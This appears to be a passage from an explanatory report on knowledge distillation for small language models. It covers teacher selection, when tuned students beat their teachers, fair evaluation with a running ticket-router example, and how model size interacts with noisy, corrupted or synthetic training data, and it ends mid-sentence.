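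Very small students can also benefit from a stronger teacher. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students with under a billion parameters to write summaries, using two teachers of the same size. The teacher that reasons before it answers scored 88.6 on a quality checklist, and the other scored 68.8. Their students scored 75.1 and 56.9, a gap of 18.2 points compared with 19.8 between the teachers. The weaker teacher's student was hardly better than the untrained model.

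The same study used a larger teacher, which added invented examples to the data. Its student scored slightly lower on summaries, at 71.0, but much higher on classification, at 66.3 against 55.3 and 57.8 for the other two students. The extra examples may explain part of this gain. These results fit the idea that a teacher's skill at the task matters more than its general strength.

They also make it less likely that the learnability gap is a general rule about small models. A summary is short, so a tiny student can copy a better one without following a long argument. Guo and colleagues' comparison of two teachers suggests the same for larger students, since the stronger teacher raised the limit on what students could learn from repeated answers.

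### Teachers that correct the student's own answers

All the methods so far train the student on text that it didn't write. When the student later makes a mistake of its own, it may be in a situation that the teacher's answers never covered. On-policy distillation tries to fix this:

1. The student writes its own answer to a question.
2. The teacher reads the answer and gives its probabilities for the next token at every point.
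3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The student therefore practises on the mistakes it actually makes. The method needs access to the teacher's probabilities, which rules out most commercial models.

A strong teacher isn't enough here either. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tried different teachers on code and maths tasks, and the most successful was a later version of the student itself. The researchers then chose four other pairs and recorded their predictions before training. In three of the four runs, the student began repeating lines such as "OK, I think the code is correct." With a 27B teacher, the answers first grew to the limit of about 98,000 tokens and then shrank to short, repetitive loops. On the study's measure of reasoning tokens, all four teachers were much further from their students than the most successful teacher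 had been from its own.

A close teacher did not guarantee success. When the same later version taught a student that had already been through SFT, the average score fell by 1.3 points, but a change that small could be due to chance. The four runs lasted only ten updates, so they show that a distant teacher can destabilise training quickly, but they don't show what a more careful set-up could achieve.

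A teacher's reasoning can also be too short, which limits how far Li and colleagues' preference for short solutions applies. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) combined a teacher's token preferences with reinforcement learning. It compared two 8B teachers that were both about 59 percent accurate, one of which had learned to give shorter answers. The student's accuracy fell from 58.96 to 56.88 percent with the more concise teacher. The paper's explanation is that the teacher could safely skip steps that the student still needed.

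Even a good teacher model can propose a bad next step when it continues another model's partial solution. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) gives examples in which the student's own next step was more valid than its stronger teacher's. Ordinary training still pushes the student towards the teacher's step, so the paper proposes judging both steps in context instead of always trusting the teacher.

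### Choosing a teacher

For the ticket router, the company should run each candidate teacher on a few hundred tickets that staff have labelled and choose the most accurate, with particular attention to rare categories. The main arguments against strong teachers don't apply here, because the labels contain no reasoning that could be too complex for the student. Lu and Smith's results are still a reason not to choose by size, since the larger of their two teachers produced the worse tweet classifier.

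If the company also wants the model to write long replies or work through technical problems, choosing a teacher is harder. A stronger teacher is most likely to help when the weaker one often fails at the task, or when both teachers write in a similar style and the student has at least 7 billion parameters. A smaller teacher may do as well or better when both teachers can already solve the training problems, especially if the student has 3 billion parameters or fewer and will train for only an epoch or two.

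A trial is more reliable than any of these guidelines. The company could collect 1,000 answers from each of three teachers, including one from the student's own family, and train a student on each set. It should then count how many of each student's answers are correct and how many finish. It should check correctness directly because a model acting as judge may just score one teacher's style higher. If the strongest teacher's student often fails to finish, the company should try more epochs or a mixture with shorter answers before rejecting that teacher.

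## When a tuned small model beats the model that taught it

Papers on small models often report that a student beat its teacher. They usually compare a small model fine-tuned for one task with a larger model that is only prompted. The prompt may be zero-shot (instructions only) or few-shot (instructions plus some worked examples).

The two models differ in both size and tuning, so the result can't separate the effects of the two. Suppose the company tested four versions of its router and got these (invented) accuracies:

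| | Prompted (%) | Tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60 | 92 |
| Large model | 88 | 95 |

The tuned small model beats the prompted large one by 4 points. But the large model is 28 points better when both are only prompted, and 3 points better when both are tuned. So tuning helped more than extra size did on this task. This isn't evidence that smaller models generalise better, meaning that they do better on new inputs after the same training.

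### How a student can overtake its teacher

A student can average out its teacher's random errors because the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of ticket. The same effect appears in chess. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on game records, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with invented facts. They simulated 100 sources, each with a random 20 percent of the facts right and random errors in the rest, then trained GPT-2 on the sources' output. At a temperature of zero, where GPT-2 always gives its most probable answer, it got more than 80 percent of the facts right. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single source. One teacher can have the same effect as many sources if it labels many similar tickets and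 its mistakes vary from ticket to ticket.

A student also learns the answer format and the boundaries between classes from thousands of examples, while a prompted teacher has to work them out from a short description. A student with a classification head can only output valid labels, which prompting doesn't guarantee. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026), 15 percent of the answers from GPT-5.6-luna, a commercial model, matched none of the four permitted labels and counted as wrong.

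Finally, the student may benefit from information that the teacher didn't have when it was tested. The company might add staff-labelled tickets to the training data, or include human examples in the teacher's prompt when generating that data but not when testing the teacher.

None of this removes systematic errors. If the teacher sends every invoice-download ticket to billing, averaging won't correct the error, and the student will learn to do the same. Human labels can correct it only if they cover enough of those tickets. Abreu and colleagues make the same point about their sources. People who don't know a subject often share misconceptions, so a majority vote can't be relied on to remove them.

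### Eleven languages and four tasks

The broadest recent test is from January 2026. Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, had Llama 3 70B invent training texts and then compared it with small models that used those texts. They grouped the languages by how much text is available in each:

- Low-resource: Azerbaijani, Romanian, Slovenian, Telugu and Welsh.
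- Medium-resource: Hebrew, Indonesian, Swahili and Thai.
- High-resource: English and German.

Three tasks covered all 11 languages: judging whether a text is positive or negative, choosing among seven topics, and choosing among ten requests to a virtual assistant, such as playing an audiobook. The fourth task, detecting sarcasm, was only in English. The teacher wrote 200 texts per label, or 100 for sarcasm, for a total of 200 to 2,000 examples per language and task. The test examples came from existing labelled datasets.

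One student was XLM-RoBERTa Large, a multilingual text classifier. The others were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, which used the synthetic texts either as examples in the prompt or for LoRA training. Pecher and colleagues ran each setup 20 times. The table shows how far two of the students finished ahead of the teacher, in percentage points of accuracy averaged over the three multilingual tasks:

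| Languages | XLM-RoBERTa, tuned | Llama 8B, examples in prompt | Llama 8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| High-resource | 5–6 | 9 | 11 |

About 50 synthetic examples were enough for the students to outperform the teacher on average, although XLM-RoBERTa needed 100 to 150 to do so reliably in English and German.

The students' results against the teacher varied widely by task. On sentiment, XLM-RoBERTa only matched the teacher in low-resource languages and scored about 5 points lower in high-resource ones. On topics, the students gained up to 5 points in low- and medium-resource languages but didn't beat the teacher in English or German. On assistant requests, they beat the teacher by up to 40 points in low-resource languages and 30 in high-resource ones, so most of the average advantage must come from this task. On sarcasm, XLM-RoBERTa beat the teacher by about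 12 points of macro-F1.

### Was the teacher given a fair chance?

Pecher and colleagues tested the teacher with a single zero-shot prompt. For the assistant requests, they asked for the "topic" of the sentence and listed ten short names, such as "calendar remove" and "datetime convert", without defining them. When the teacher wrote the training data, its prompt contained ten human examples and an explanation of the label. The students therefore benefited indirectly from human examples that the teacher didn't see during the test.

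With synthetic examples in its prompt and no tuning, Llama 8B beat the 70B teacher by 15 points in low-resource languages. Two examples per label were usually enough. Tuning added only about 3 more points, so most of the advantage seems to come from having examples. The obvious next test is to give the teacher the same examples, which Pecher and colleagues didn't do.

Writing a text for a given label may also be easier for the teacher than classifying an existing text. If the prompt asks for a Welsh sentence about setting an alarm, the label is already fixed. The student can then learn from more accurate labels than the teacher would have chosen for the same texts. For the router, this would mean asking the teacher to write account-access tickets instead of recognising them. It wouldn't help with invoice downloads if the teacher wrote no tickets about them when asked for "technical" ones.

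The benefit of adding synthetic examples also shrank quickly. With up to 100 training examples, XLM-RoBERTa did about as well when trained on synthetic texts as on human-labelled ones. With 400, training on human-labelled texts gave scores up to 10 points higher in low- and medium-resource languages and up to 5 points higher in high-resource ones.

### Smaller margins on other narrow tasks

When the teacher labels real text, the student usually scores close to the teacher. Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024), in *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, had GPT-4o sort news articles in four languages into 17 topics and trained XLM-RoBERTa Large on the labels. On 1,129 articles labelled by a person, the best student had a macro-F1 of 74.6 and the teacher 73.1. Their accuracy differed by about 14 articles. Averaged over repeated training runs, student and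 teacher were less than a point apart, effectively a tie. Two human annotators agreed with each other about as often as they agreed with GPT-4o, so some of the disputed articles may not have a single right answer.

A small model may score slightly higher than its teacher only by chance. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (October 2026), Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label 11,451 tweets by whether they described a specific threat. The four small classifiers they trained on these labels had F1 scores of 92.4 to 93.3 on human-labelled tweets. The teacher had scored 92.3, but on a different sample of 400 tweets. The best student's accuracy was only 1.6 points higher than the teacher's, and with two samples of that size, a difference of two points could easily be chance.

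The same classifiers did better when trained on only 1,497 human labels, scoring 93.5 to 95.4. But choosing the teacher and using it to label all the tweets cost less than 70 cents.

*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) reports a more convincing win. Its method lets the teacher list more than one possible label for a text, then trains a small model on these candidates. On TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by type, this method beat GPT-4o's few-shot labels by 8.8 percent. This baseline is stronger than a zero-shot one because the teacher's prompt included worked examples. The candidates keep some of the uncertainty that a single label discards, and clearer examples can help the student choose between them.

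A small student can beat even a tuned teacher. Kaddour and Liu fine-tuned their 20-billion-parameter teacher on about 1,650 human dialogue examples, then had it write replies for roughly 16,500 more. They trained BART-Large, a much smaller text generator, on both sets. It scored 39.6 on overlap with the human replies, compared with 34.6 for the teacher. This measure rewards similar wording, so the student may have been closer to the human style without giving more useful replies.

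In information extraction, Merdjanovska and colleagues trained a student to find names in text, and it scored slightly below its teacher. For tool calling, in which a model writes requests to other software, many papers report large gains without testing the teacher. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), tuning on synthetic data raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on simple Python calls from 50 to 82 percent, but this doesn't show whether the student beat the model that wrote the data. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reports that a 14B model matched Qwen3-235B in many areas of two tool-use tests. The smaller model was also trained with rewards in simulated environments, so its success didn't come only from copying a teacher's answers.

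### What a fair test contains

To find out whether its router beats the teacher, the company needs gold labels, tickets from real use and a well-prompted teacher. Staff should label the test tickets without seeing the teacher's answers. The tickets should be recent and include short, vague and badly written ones. Kurniawan and colleagues dropped 103 tweets that their two annotators disagreed on, which makes the labels more reliable but probably makes the test easier than real use. If staff can't agree on some tickets, the company can report the results for those separately.

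The teacher's prompt should contain:

- the definitions and rules for difficult cases that staff use
- worked examples, including any human examples that helped to create the training data
- a fixed answer format, with another attempt if the answer matches none of the teams.

The company should try several prompts on its gold-labelled validation tickets, then use the best one on the test set. It should choose the student's settings the same way, because picking the best of several students by their test scores would give the student an unfair advantage.

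Both models should answer the same tickets. If b is the number of tickets that only the student gets right, c the number that only the teacher gets right, and n the total, then:

difference in accuracy = (b − c)/n

standard error ≈ √(b + c)/n

The standard error is the typical size of a chance difference. Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 tickets, and the student alone is right on 45 while the teacher alone is right on 25. The student leads by 2 points and the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the lead is probably real. If each model had answered a different 1,000 tickets, with accuracies of around 90 percent, the standard error would be about 1.3 points and the same lead could well be chance.

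### How teacher-made tests mislead

A test that uses the teacher's labels can hide a student's win completely, because the teacher scores 100 percent by definition.

Scoring against the teacher's tags can also make a student appear to beat other models when it doesn't. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B tag themes in conversations about health and vaccines. Llama's average F1 was 62 when scored against GPT-4's tags, but only 44 against tags from people who had worked independently. The two models agreed with each other more than with people. A student trained on GPT-4's tags would probably benefit even more than Llama from being scored against them, whether or not its own tags were right.

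Having people check the teacher's labels doesn't solve this. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions before choosing their own tags, GPT-4's F1 against their answers rose from 47 to 79. The task was subjective and the annotators were crowdworkers rather than experts, so the effect may be smaller for tickets with clear rules. But staff who see "billing" already filled in may accept it for an invoice-download ticket, which would raise the scores of both the teacher and any student that had copied the mistake.

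Park and colleagues say their pipeline lets small models eventually match or surpass commercial ones, but their results for summaries depend heavily on which model judges them and on the pass mark. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge and a pass mark of 50 out of 100, 99 percent of the tuned Llama 3 8B's summaries passed for precision, compared with 100 percent of GPT-4o's. When GPT-4o judged the same summaries with a pass mark of 70, the figures were 75 and 96 percent.

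Invented test inputs can also favour the student model if they resemble its training data. *SCRIBE* (2025) trained small models to answer students' questions about their online courses, but real students wrote only 75 of its 192 test questions. A paper that mixes real and invented questions should report the score on the real ones separately.

### When the inputs change

A tuned model can lose its lead quickly if new inputs lack the clues it learned to use. Huynh and Pham trained several models to tell which of four mental health forums a Reddit post came from. The labels came from the forums, so this was not a test of a student against its teacher. About 69 percent of the posts from the anxiety forum contained "anxiety" or a related word. Huynh and Pham tested the models on the original posts and again after deleting the names of all four conditions. These are the F1 scores for anxiety:

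| Model | Original posts | Names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, tuned | 81.2 | 55.9 |
| BERT, tuned | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| MentalBERT, tuned | 83.1 | 70.2 |
| Classifier using word counts | 78.1 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5.6-luna, zero-shot | 80.6 | 72.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, zero-shot | 84.6 | not tested |

The tuned Qwen model was slightly ahead of GPT-5.6-luna on the original posts and 16 points behind it on the edited ones. It had probably learned to rely on the names of the conditions. Tuning alone can't explain the drop, because the much smaller BERT models were also tuned and lost only half as much. They had trained on about three times as many posts, which may have helped.

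Other changes do less harm. Kuzman and Ljubešić trained students on news in one language and tested them in another. The student trained on Croatian scored 73.9 on Greek articles, about the same as GPT-4o, but the one trained on Greek scored 67.4 on Croatian articles, nearly 5 points below GPT-4o. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) found that tuned models also improved on outside tests with unfamiliar tools, though by less. Precision in calling tools rose by at most 18.1 percent on those tests, compared with 47.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B on the dataset's own test.

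A new product, or a change in what the company calls its invoices, might make the router less accurate. If the company adds a fifth team, it can describe the team in the teacher's prompt the same day, but the router needs new examples and another round of training. A router that beat the teacher on last year's tickets may not beat it on new ones, so the company should keep labelling a small sample of new tickets and compare both models on it.

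### Have better prompted models closed the gap?

On some tasks they have. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, compared tuned classifiers with nine zero-shot models on 14 human-labelled test sets. One of the classifiers was the news-topic student that had learned from GPT-4o. The table gives average ranks for some of the models, where 1 is best and 10 is worst:

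| Model | English | South Slavic languages | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.33 | 2.55 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.45 | 2.36 |
| Tuned classifiers | 4.67 | 2.82 | 3.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.33 | 3.55 | 3.50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.00 | 8.73 | 8.79 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was far behind the tuned classifiers, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 were ahead of them on average. The prompted models did best on sentiment, where most matched or beat the tuned classifier. Tuned classifiers beat most prompted models on topics and genres, which follow specific guidelines. Their lead on genres in South Slavic languages may be inflated, because those test sets were small and left out the harder texts. Pecher and colleagues also found that prompted models were hardest to beat on sentiment, and that the advantage of tuning was smallest in English and German.

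Tuned small models still beat prompted large ones on some tasks. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tested models on classifying 2,000 events from a database of terrorist attacks. The weakest tuned model got 72.9 percent right, while Gemini 3 Flash, the best prompted one, got 65.9 percent, though according to the paper, worked examples in the prompt would probably have helped. On the Reddit posts, Claude Sonnet 5 beat every tuned model, but GPT-5.6-luna beat only the word-count classifier.

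All three comparisons used zero-shot prompts, and none included the strongest models of late 2026, so they probably understate what a well-prompted model can do now. Tuning is most likely to keep its advantage where categories follow local conventions that are hard to describe in a prompt but easy to learn from many correct labels.

A student model can be worth using even if it doesn't beat its teacher. In Pecher and colleagues' experiments, the 70B teacher took 15 hours on a graphics processor to complete a full run, while XLM-RoBERTa took 10 minutes, including its training. If the router matches its teacher on a fair test, the company can choose the router for its speed and lower cost.

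## Whether a larger student makes better use of the same data

If the company chooses the router over the teacher, it still has to decide how large the router should be. A larger student usually scores higher than a smaller one trained on the same examples. But it usually scored higher before training too, so its final score doesn't show how much it learned from the examples.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training on the company's tickets raises a 1B student's accuracy from 40 to 85 percent and an 8B student's from 75 to 88 percent. The 8B student is the better router, but the 1B student gained 45 points from the data while the 8B student gained 13. Final accuracy matters for choosing a model, and the size of the gain matters for deciding whether more labels are worth buying.

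### Scores usually rise with size

In the experiments on the learnability gap, Li and colleagues trained students of many sizes on identical sets of maths solutions. The table gives their average scores after training on solutions from a large and a small teacher:

| Student | Qwen2.5-72B's solutions (%) | Qwen2.5-3B's solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2 | 33.0 |
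| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Each Qwen student beat the next smaller one on both sets, and also on the sets of long and short traces. The benefit of extra size depended on the solutions. On MATH, the largest of the five tests, the 7B student scored 13.8 points higher than the 3B after training on the large teacher's solutions, but only 3.3 points higher after training on the small teacher's.

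Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning for the smaller students and LoRA, with a learning rate ten times higher, for students above 14 billion parameters. The largest students in the table therefore differ from the others in training method as well as size.

Miranda and colleagues also saw gains from size when they built a model for Tagalog, a language they had left out of their main experiments. Gemma 3 students with 12 and 27 billion parameters scored higher on a Filipino test than one with 4 billion. These gains were smaller than the gain from switching to a teacher in the student's own model family.

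### Smaller students can gain more

None of those results separates what the students learned from what they already knew. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) gives scores from before and after training. The models it studies choose from a numbered list of options, and each option's score is the probability the model gives to its number. One of the paper's tests, Banking77, is close to the router's job because the model must match a bank customer's message to one of 77 intents.

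They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3.5-4B on the same human-labelled mixture of intent, reasoning and long-document examples:

| Test | 0.6B, before (%) | 0.6B, after (%) | 4B, before (%) | 4B, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 22.2 | 60.5 | 69.0 | 75.2 |
| Average of six other tests | 57.9 | 59.1 | 78.6 | 78.9 |
| JevBench (231 mixed decisions) | 56.7 | 58.0 | 81.4 | 80.1 |

On Banking77, training cut the 4B model's lead over the 0.6B model from 47 points to 15. Training removed about half of the 0.6B model's errors and only a fifth of the 4B model's, so the smaller model's greater room to improve doesn't fully explain its larger gain. Li and Wagle think the 0.6B model gained partly by learning to follow the answer format, which the 4B model could already do.

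The two models come from different generations of Qwen, so size isn't their only difference. The training labels also came from people, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of noise. But Liu and colleagues also found that the 1B student gained far more from synthetic science questions than the 8B one.

In another run, Li and Wagle trained both models on a narrow task, using only intent examples. Both improved on Banking77 and got worse on JevBench, but the larger model gained less and lost more. The 4B model gained 7.7 points on Banking77 but lost 6.5 on JevBench, partly because it answered "yes" too often after training. The 0.6B model gained 41.8 points on Banking77 and lost 3.0 on JevBench.

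### When the smaller student scores higher

In Li and colleagues' table, Llama-3.2-3B beat the larger Llama-3.1-8B by about 7 points after training on the large teacher's solutions and by about 6 after training on the small teacher's. It also scored 1.6 points higher with short traces and scored lower only with long ones.

The result also holds on MATH, a larger test with 5,000 problems. With the small teacher's solutions, the 3B student scored 47.9 percent and the 8B student scored 37.6 percent, a gap too large to come from the choice of test problems.

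It is also weak evidence that small models learn better. Llama 3.2 is a later release than Llama 3.1, so the two students differ in more than size. The 8B student's average ranged from 25.1 to 35.2 percent across the four training sets, while the 3B student's stayed between 31.2 and 33.1. The training apparently suited the 8B student badly. Li and colleagues trained both students at the same learning rate for two epochs, and a lower rate or fewer epochs might have worked better for the larger one. Their tables don't give scores from before training, so they don't show whether the 8B student started lower or lost ability during training.

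There is weaker evidence for other cases where a smaller model did better than a larger one. In the label-flip experiments, GPT-2 beat the larger and newer Qwen2-0.5B on sentiment when 40 percent of the labels were wrong, but results at that noise level varied widely with the random seed.

### How much data each size can use

A larger student may use more data before it stops improving. *OptimSyn* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000 to 40,000 synthetic medical questions and answers. The 8B student improved on most tests until it had about 25,000 to 30,000 examples, and by 40,000 its scores had levelled off or fallen slightly. The 14B student kept improving on four of the tests and did best overall with all 40,000, though its score on one test of health conversations peaked earlier.

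Fan and colleagues conclude that smaller models fill up sooner and that too much synthetic data can even harm them. The data came from an unusual process, which affects how far the result carries over:

1. A "prompter" model read a medical document and wrote instructions for a good question and answer.
2. Qwen3-235B followed the instructions and wrote one example.
3. Software estimated the example's influence, meaning how well the parameter changes it would cause in the 8B student matched those that would lower its loss on a set of medical exam questions.
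4. Reinforcement learning trained the prompter to write instructions that led to high-influence examples.

The process therefore tailored the data to the 8B student. This should have favoured that student, so its earlier peak is slightly more convincing. However, the exam questions that guided the process came from the MedQA test split, which was also one of the final tests.

The declines were small, and chance could explain them. MedQA has 1,273 test questions, which gives a score near 59 percent a margin of error of about 2.7 points. The experiment also stopped at 40,000 examples, so the 14B student's peak is unknown. Showing that the best amount of data grows steadily with the student's size would take more model sizes and repeated runs. In Qin and colleagues' extrapolated curves for synthetic maths, however, the 8B student peaks on less data than the 3B.

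### Twenty-three models and four kinds of corruption

Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) made the largest comparison of small models on bad data in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*. They trained 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2, Phi-4, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 families. They used both the base and instruction-tuned versions of every model except Phi-4 Mini.

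The clean training set had 11,265 instructions with answers. Scaria and colleagues left the instructions alone and corrupted 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the answers in one of four ways:

- They reversed the order of the letters.
- They reversed the order of the words.
- They swapped in an answer to some other question, chosen at random.
- They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a false answer in the right format. Asked for the three largest countries, for example, it would list Vatican City, Monaco and San Marino.

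They used the false and irrelevant answers only with the 12 instruction-tuned models. This made 280 training runs, one for each combination. They then asked each model 2,018 questions, mostly about science, history, geography and general knowledge. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each answer was correct and whether it followed the corrupted pattern. These are the averages across models:

| Corruption | Answers that followed the pattern | Accuracy |
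|---|---|---|
| Letters reversed | Nearly all, even at 25% corruption | Near zero from 25% upwards |
| Words reversed | Nearly all, even at 25% corruption | About 45% at 25% corruption, then lower |
| Irrelevant answers | Nearly all only at 100% corruption | Fell gradually from 80% to zero |
| False answers | Levelled off at about 70% | About 25% even at high corruption |

Larger models were not reliably more robust to reversed text, and model family mattered more than size. With reversed words, accuracy among the Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with size, from 19.6 percent at 0.5B to 51.2 percent at 3B. Among the Gemma 3 models, the 4B did best, but the 1B did worse than the 270M. The SmolLM2 models were fragile at every size. Instruction tuning didn't reliably help either, since the base version of the smallest Gemma model scored 38.7 percent and the instruction-tuned version scored 8.3 percent.

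The scores for reversed text call for caution. Models wrote nearly every answer backwards, which is odd because three quarters of their training answers were normal. Software reversed the answers before accuracy was judged, and it seems to have done this to every answer in the reversal experiments. If so, it would have scrambled any answer a model had written normally.

Two details fit this explanation. Gemma 3 4B's overlap with the correct answers rose from 10.1 to 15.4 as the share of letter-reversed training data grew from 25 to 100 percent, although more corruption should have lowered it. Also, the only two models that did well at 25 percent letter reversal had the lowest BLEU scores of all 23 models. The base Llama 3.2 3B got 47.0 percent right and the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B got 25.2 percent, while most models scored below 5 percent. These two may have answered normally, and the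 judge may have recognised some of their answers after the software reversed them.

The irrelevant answers better show how these models handle noise. With 75 percent of the training answers swapped, the models' own answers still resembled the correct ones in meaning, and that resemblance collapsed only at 100 percent. The swapped answers had nothing in common with one another, so their effects largely cancelled out, as those of random label errors do.

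### Better models learned to be wrong more readily

When trained on the false answers, larger models followed the pattern more often, especially in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. Phi-4 Mini, the most accurate model before training, lost the most accuracy. Scaria and colleagues call this the "capability curse", meaning that a model that is better at following instructions also learns more easily to follow them badly.

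Part of the curse comes from measuring it by the drop in accuracy, since a model that starts with higher accuracy can lose more. Phi-4 Mini started at 96.6 percent and the smallest Gemma at 42.1. If both fell to 25 percent, Phi-4 Mini would lose 72 points and the Gemma 17, though they would be equally unreliable. The other measure doesn't have this problem, but it depends partly on skill. An answer counted as following the pattern only if it had the requested form and contradicted the details, so a muddled wrong answer from a weak model might not count.

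All the models trained for five epochs at the same learning rate, which may have suited some sizes better than others. The baseline scores came from the original instruction-tuned models, and no model was fine-tuned on the clean training set for comparison, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the noise in the data.

The false answers also differ from an ordinary teacher's mistakes in ways that favour capable students. Gemini had instructions to obey the general request and violate the specific one. Another model scored each answer, and Gemini rewrote any that wasn't clearly wrong. As a result, the answers on every topic follow the same rule of giving the opposite of what the question asks for. A student that learns this rule from questions about geography can apply it to questions about energy.

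Following that rule also takes knowledge. A model can name the three smallest countries instead of the three largest only if it knows which countries are small. A weaker model may fail to give either the right answer or its opposite.

A teacher meant to answer correctly makes fewer mistakes, mostly on questions that are hard or unclear, and these mistakes don't form a general pattern of contradiction. The teacher that sends invoice-download tickets to billing does follow a rule, but the rule covers one kind of ticket and is simple enough for a student of any size to learn. The capability curse is therefore a warning about deliberately poisoned data, and only weak evidence that a larger router would copy more of its teacher's unintended mistakes.

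### What a larger student does with wrong labels

A larger student has more capacity to memorise errors, but at the router's scale this probably makes little difference. BERT, with only about 110 million parameters, memorised enough of the random errors in Zhu and colleagues' 108,000 news articles to ruin its accuracy, so 1B and 8B students both have ample capacity to memorise the mistakes in 8,000 tickets.

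The ability to recognise where the teacher goes wrong may matter more, because a student can copy a systematic error only if it can identify the inputs on which the error occurs. If the teacher mislabels tickets only when the customer is being sarcastic, a weak student may not detect the sarcasm and so can't learn the error. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that the students that often lost accuracy within the first epoch were those much stronger than their teacher.

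However, larger models tend to know more from pretraining, so they should resist scattered errors better than smaller models. They lose this advantage when the data contains enough examples of a systematic error.

The amount of text a model was pretrained on can matter as much as its size. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared versions of OLMo-1B pretrained on different amounts of text. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 percent worse on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They argue that longer pretraining makes the parameters more sensitive, so the same amount of fine-tuning does more damage to what the model learned in pretraining. Developers often pretrain small models on a lot of text for their size, so fine-tuning on the same tickets may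 affect two students with the same number of parameters quite differently.

Some tasks are too easy for a larger model to help. In the IT ticket study, a linear classifier did almost as well as DistilBERT, which left little room for a larger network to improve. The teacher's labels can also limit the gain from a larger student. If a 1B router already agrees with its teacher on 98 percent of new tickets, an 8B router trained on the same labels can mostly just learn to match the teacher on the other 2 percent. To score much higher on gold labels, it would have to disagree with the teacher where the teacher is wrong.

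### The theory of strong model collapse

"Model collapse" is the decline in models that train on other models' output, often over several generations. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data can cause it. "Collapse" here means that the error stops falling as the dataset grows, not that the model produces gibberish.

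Their simplest case is a linear rule that predicts a number from d features. The real and synthetic examples have the same kinds of input, drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The real answers follow one rule and the synthetic answers follow another that differs from it at random. For a learner without regularisation that has more examples than features, the error on real data is approximately

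E ≈ σ²φ/(1 − φ) + [p₂² + p₁p₂φ/(1 − φ)]c²

Here φ is d/n, the number of features divided by the number of training examples. The shares of real and synthetic data are p₁ and p₂, σ² is the variance of the random noise in the answers, and c² is the average squared difference between the two rules' answers. As n grows, φ goes to zero and the error approaches p₂²c², a floor of the same form as in Li and Zou's analysis.

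Suppose there are 100 features and both σ² and c² equal 1. With 10,000 examples, the error is about 0.010 if all of them are real and 0.021 if a tenth are synthetic. With a million examples, the errors are 0.0001 and 0.0101. Using a hundred times as much data therefore removes 99 percent of the error when all the examples are real, but only about half when a tenth are synthetic.

Dohmatob and colleagues studied model size using a simplified neural network. Its first layer has m random units that never change, and training adjusts only the m weights that combine their outputs. When m equals n, the number of training examples, the network has just enough weights to fit every example, and without regularisation its test error rises sharply. This point is called the interpolation threshold.

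Below the threshold, larger networks generally suffer more from synthetic data that differs clearly from the real data, because they can fit the wrong rule more closely. Above the threshold, extra size can reduce this harm but never removes it. In a simulation with 450 real and 50 synthetic examples, the largest networks performed best when the synthetic data was good and medium-sized networks performed best when it was poor, while very small networks were never the best choice.

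Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models with 124, 166 and 204 million parameters from scratch on children's stories that another GPT-2 had written. The larger models predicted the original stories better when trained on fewer than about 10 billion tokens, but the smaller ones did better beyond about 30 billion. This matches the theory if the extra text moved the models from one side of the threshold to the other, but they tested only three sizes, all tiny by current standards.

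The theory is a poor guide to choosing a router because its networks start with no knowledge, while a pretrained student doesn't use its parameters as if they were all free. Its results are also about squared error in predicting a number, while a router only has to pick the right team. So although a student with billions of parameters and 8,000 tickets is far beyond the threshold by a simple count, more size may not help. The theory does show that size can either increase or reduce the damage from the same synthetic data, so the company shouldn't assume either.

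### Is the difference real?

Many comparisons between sizes come down to a few points, so it helps to know how large a difference chance can produce. For a model with accuracy p on n test items, the 95 percent margin of error is about

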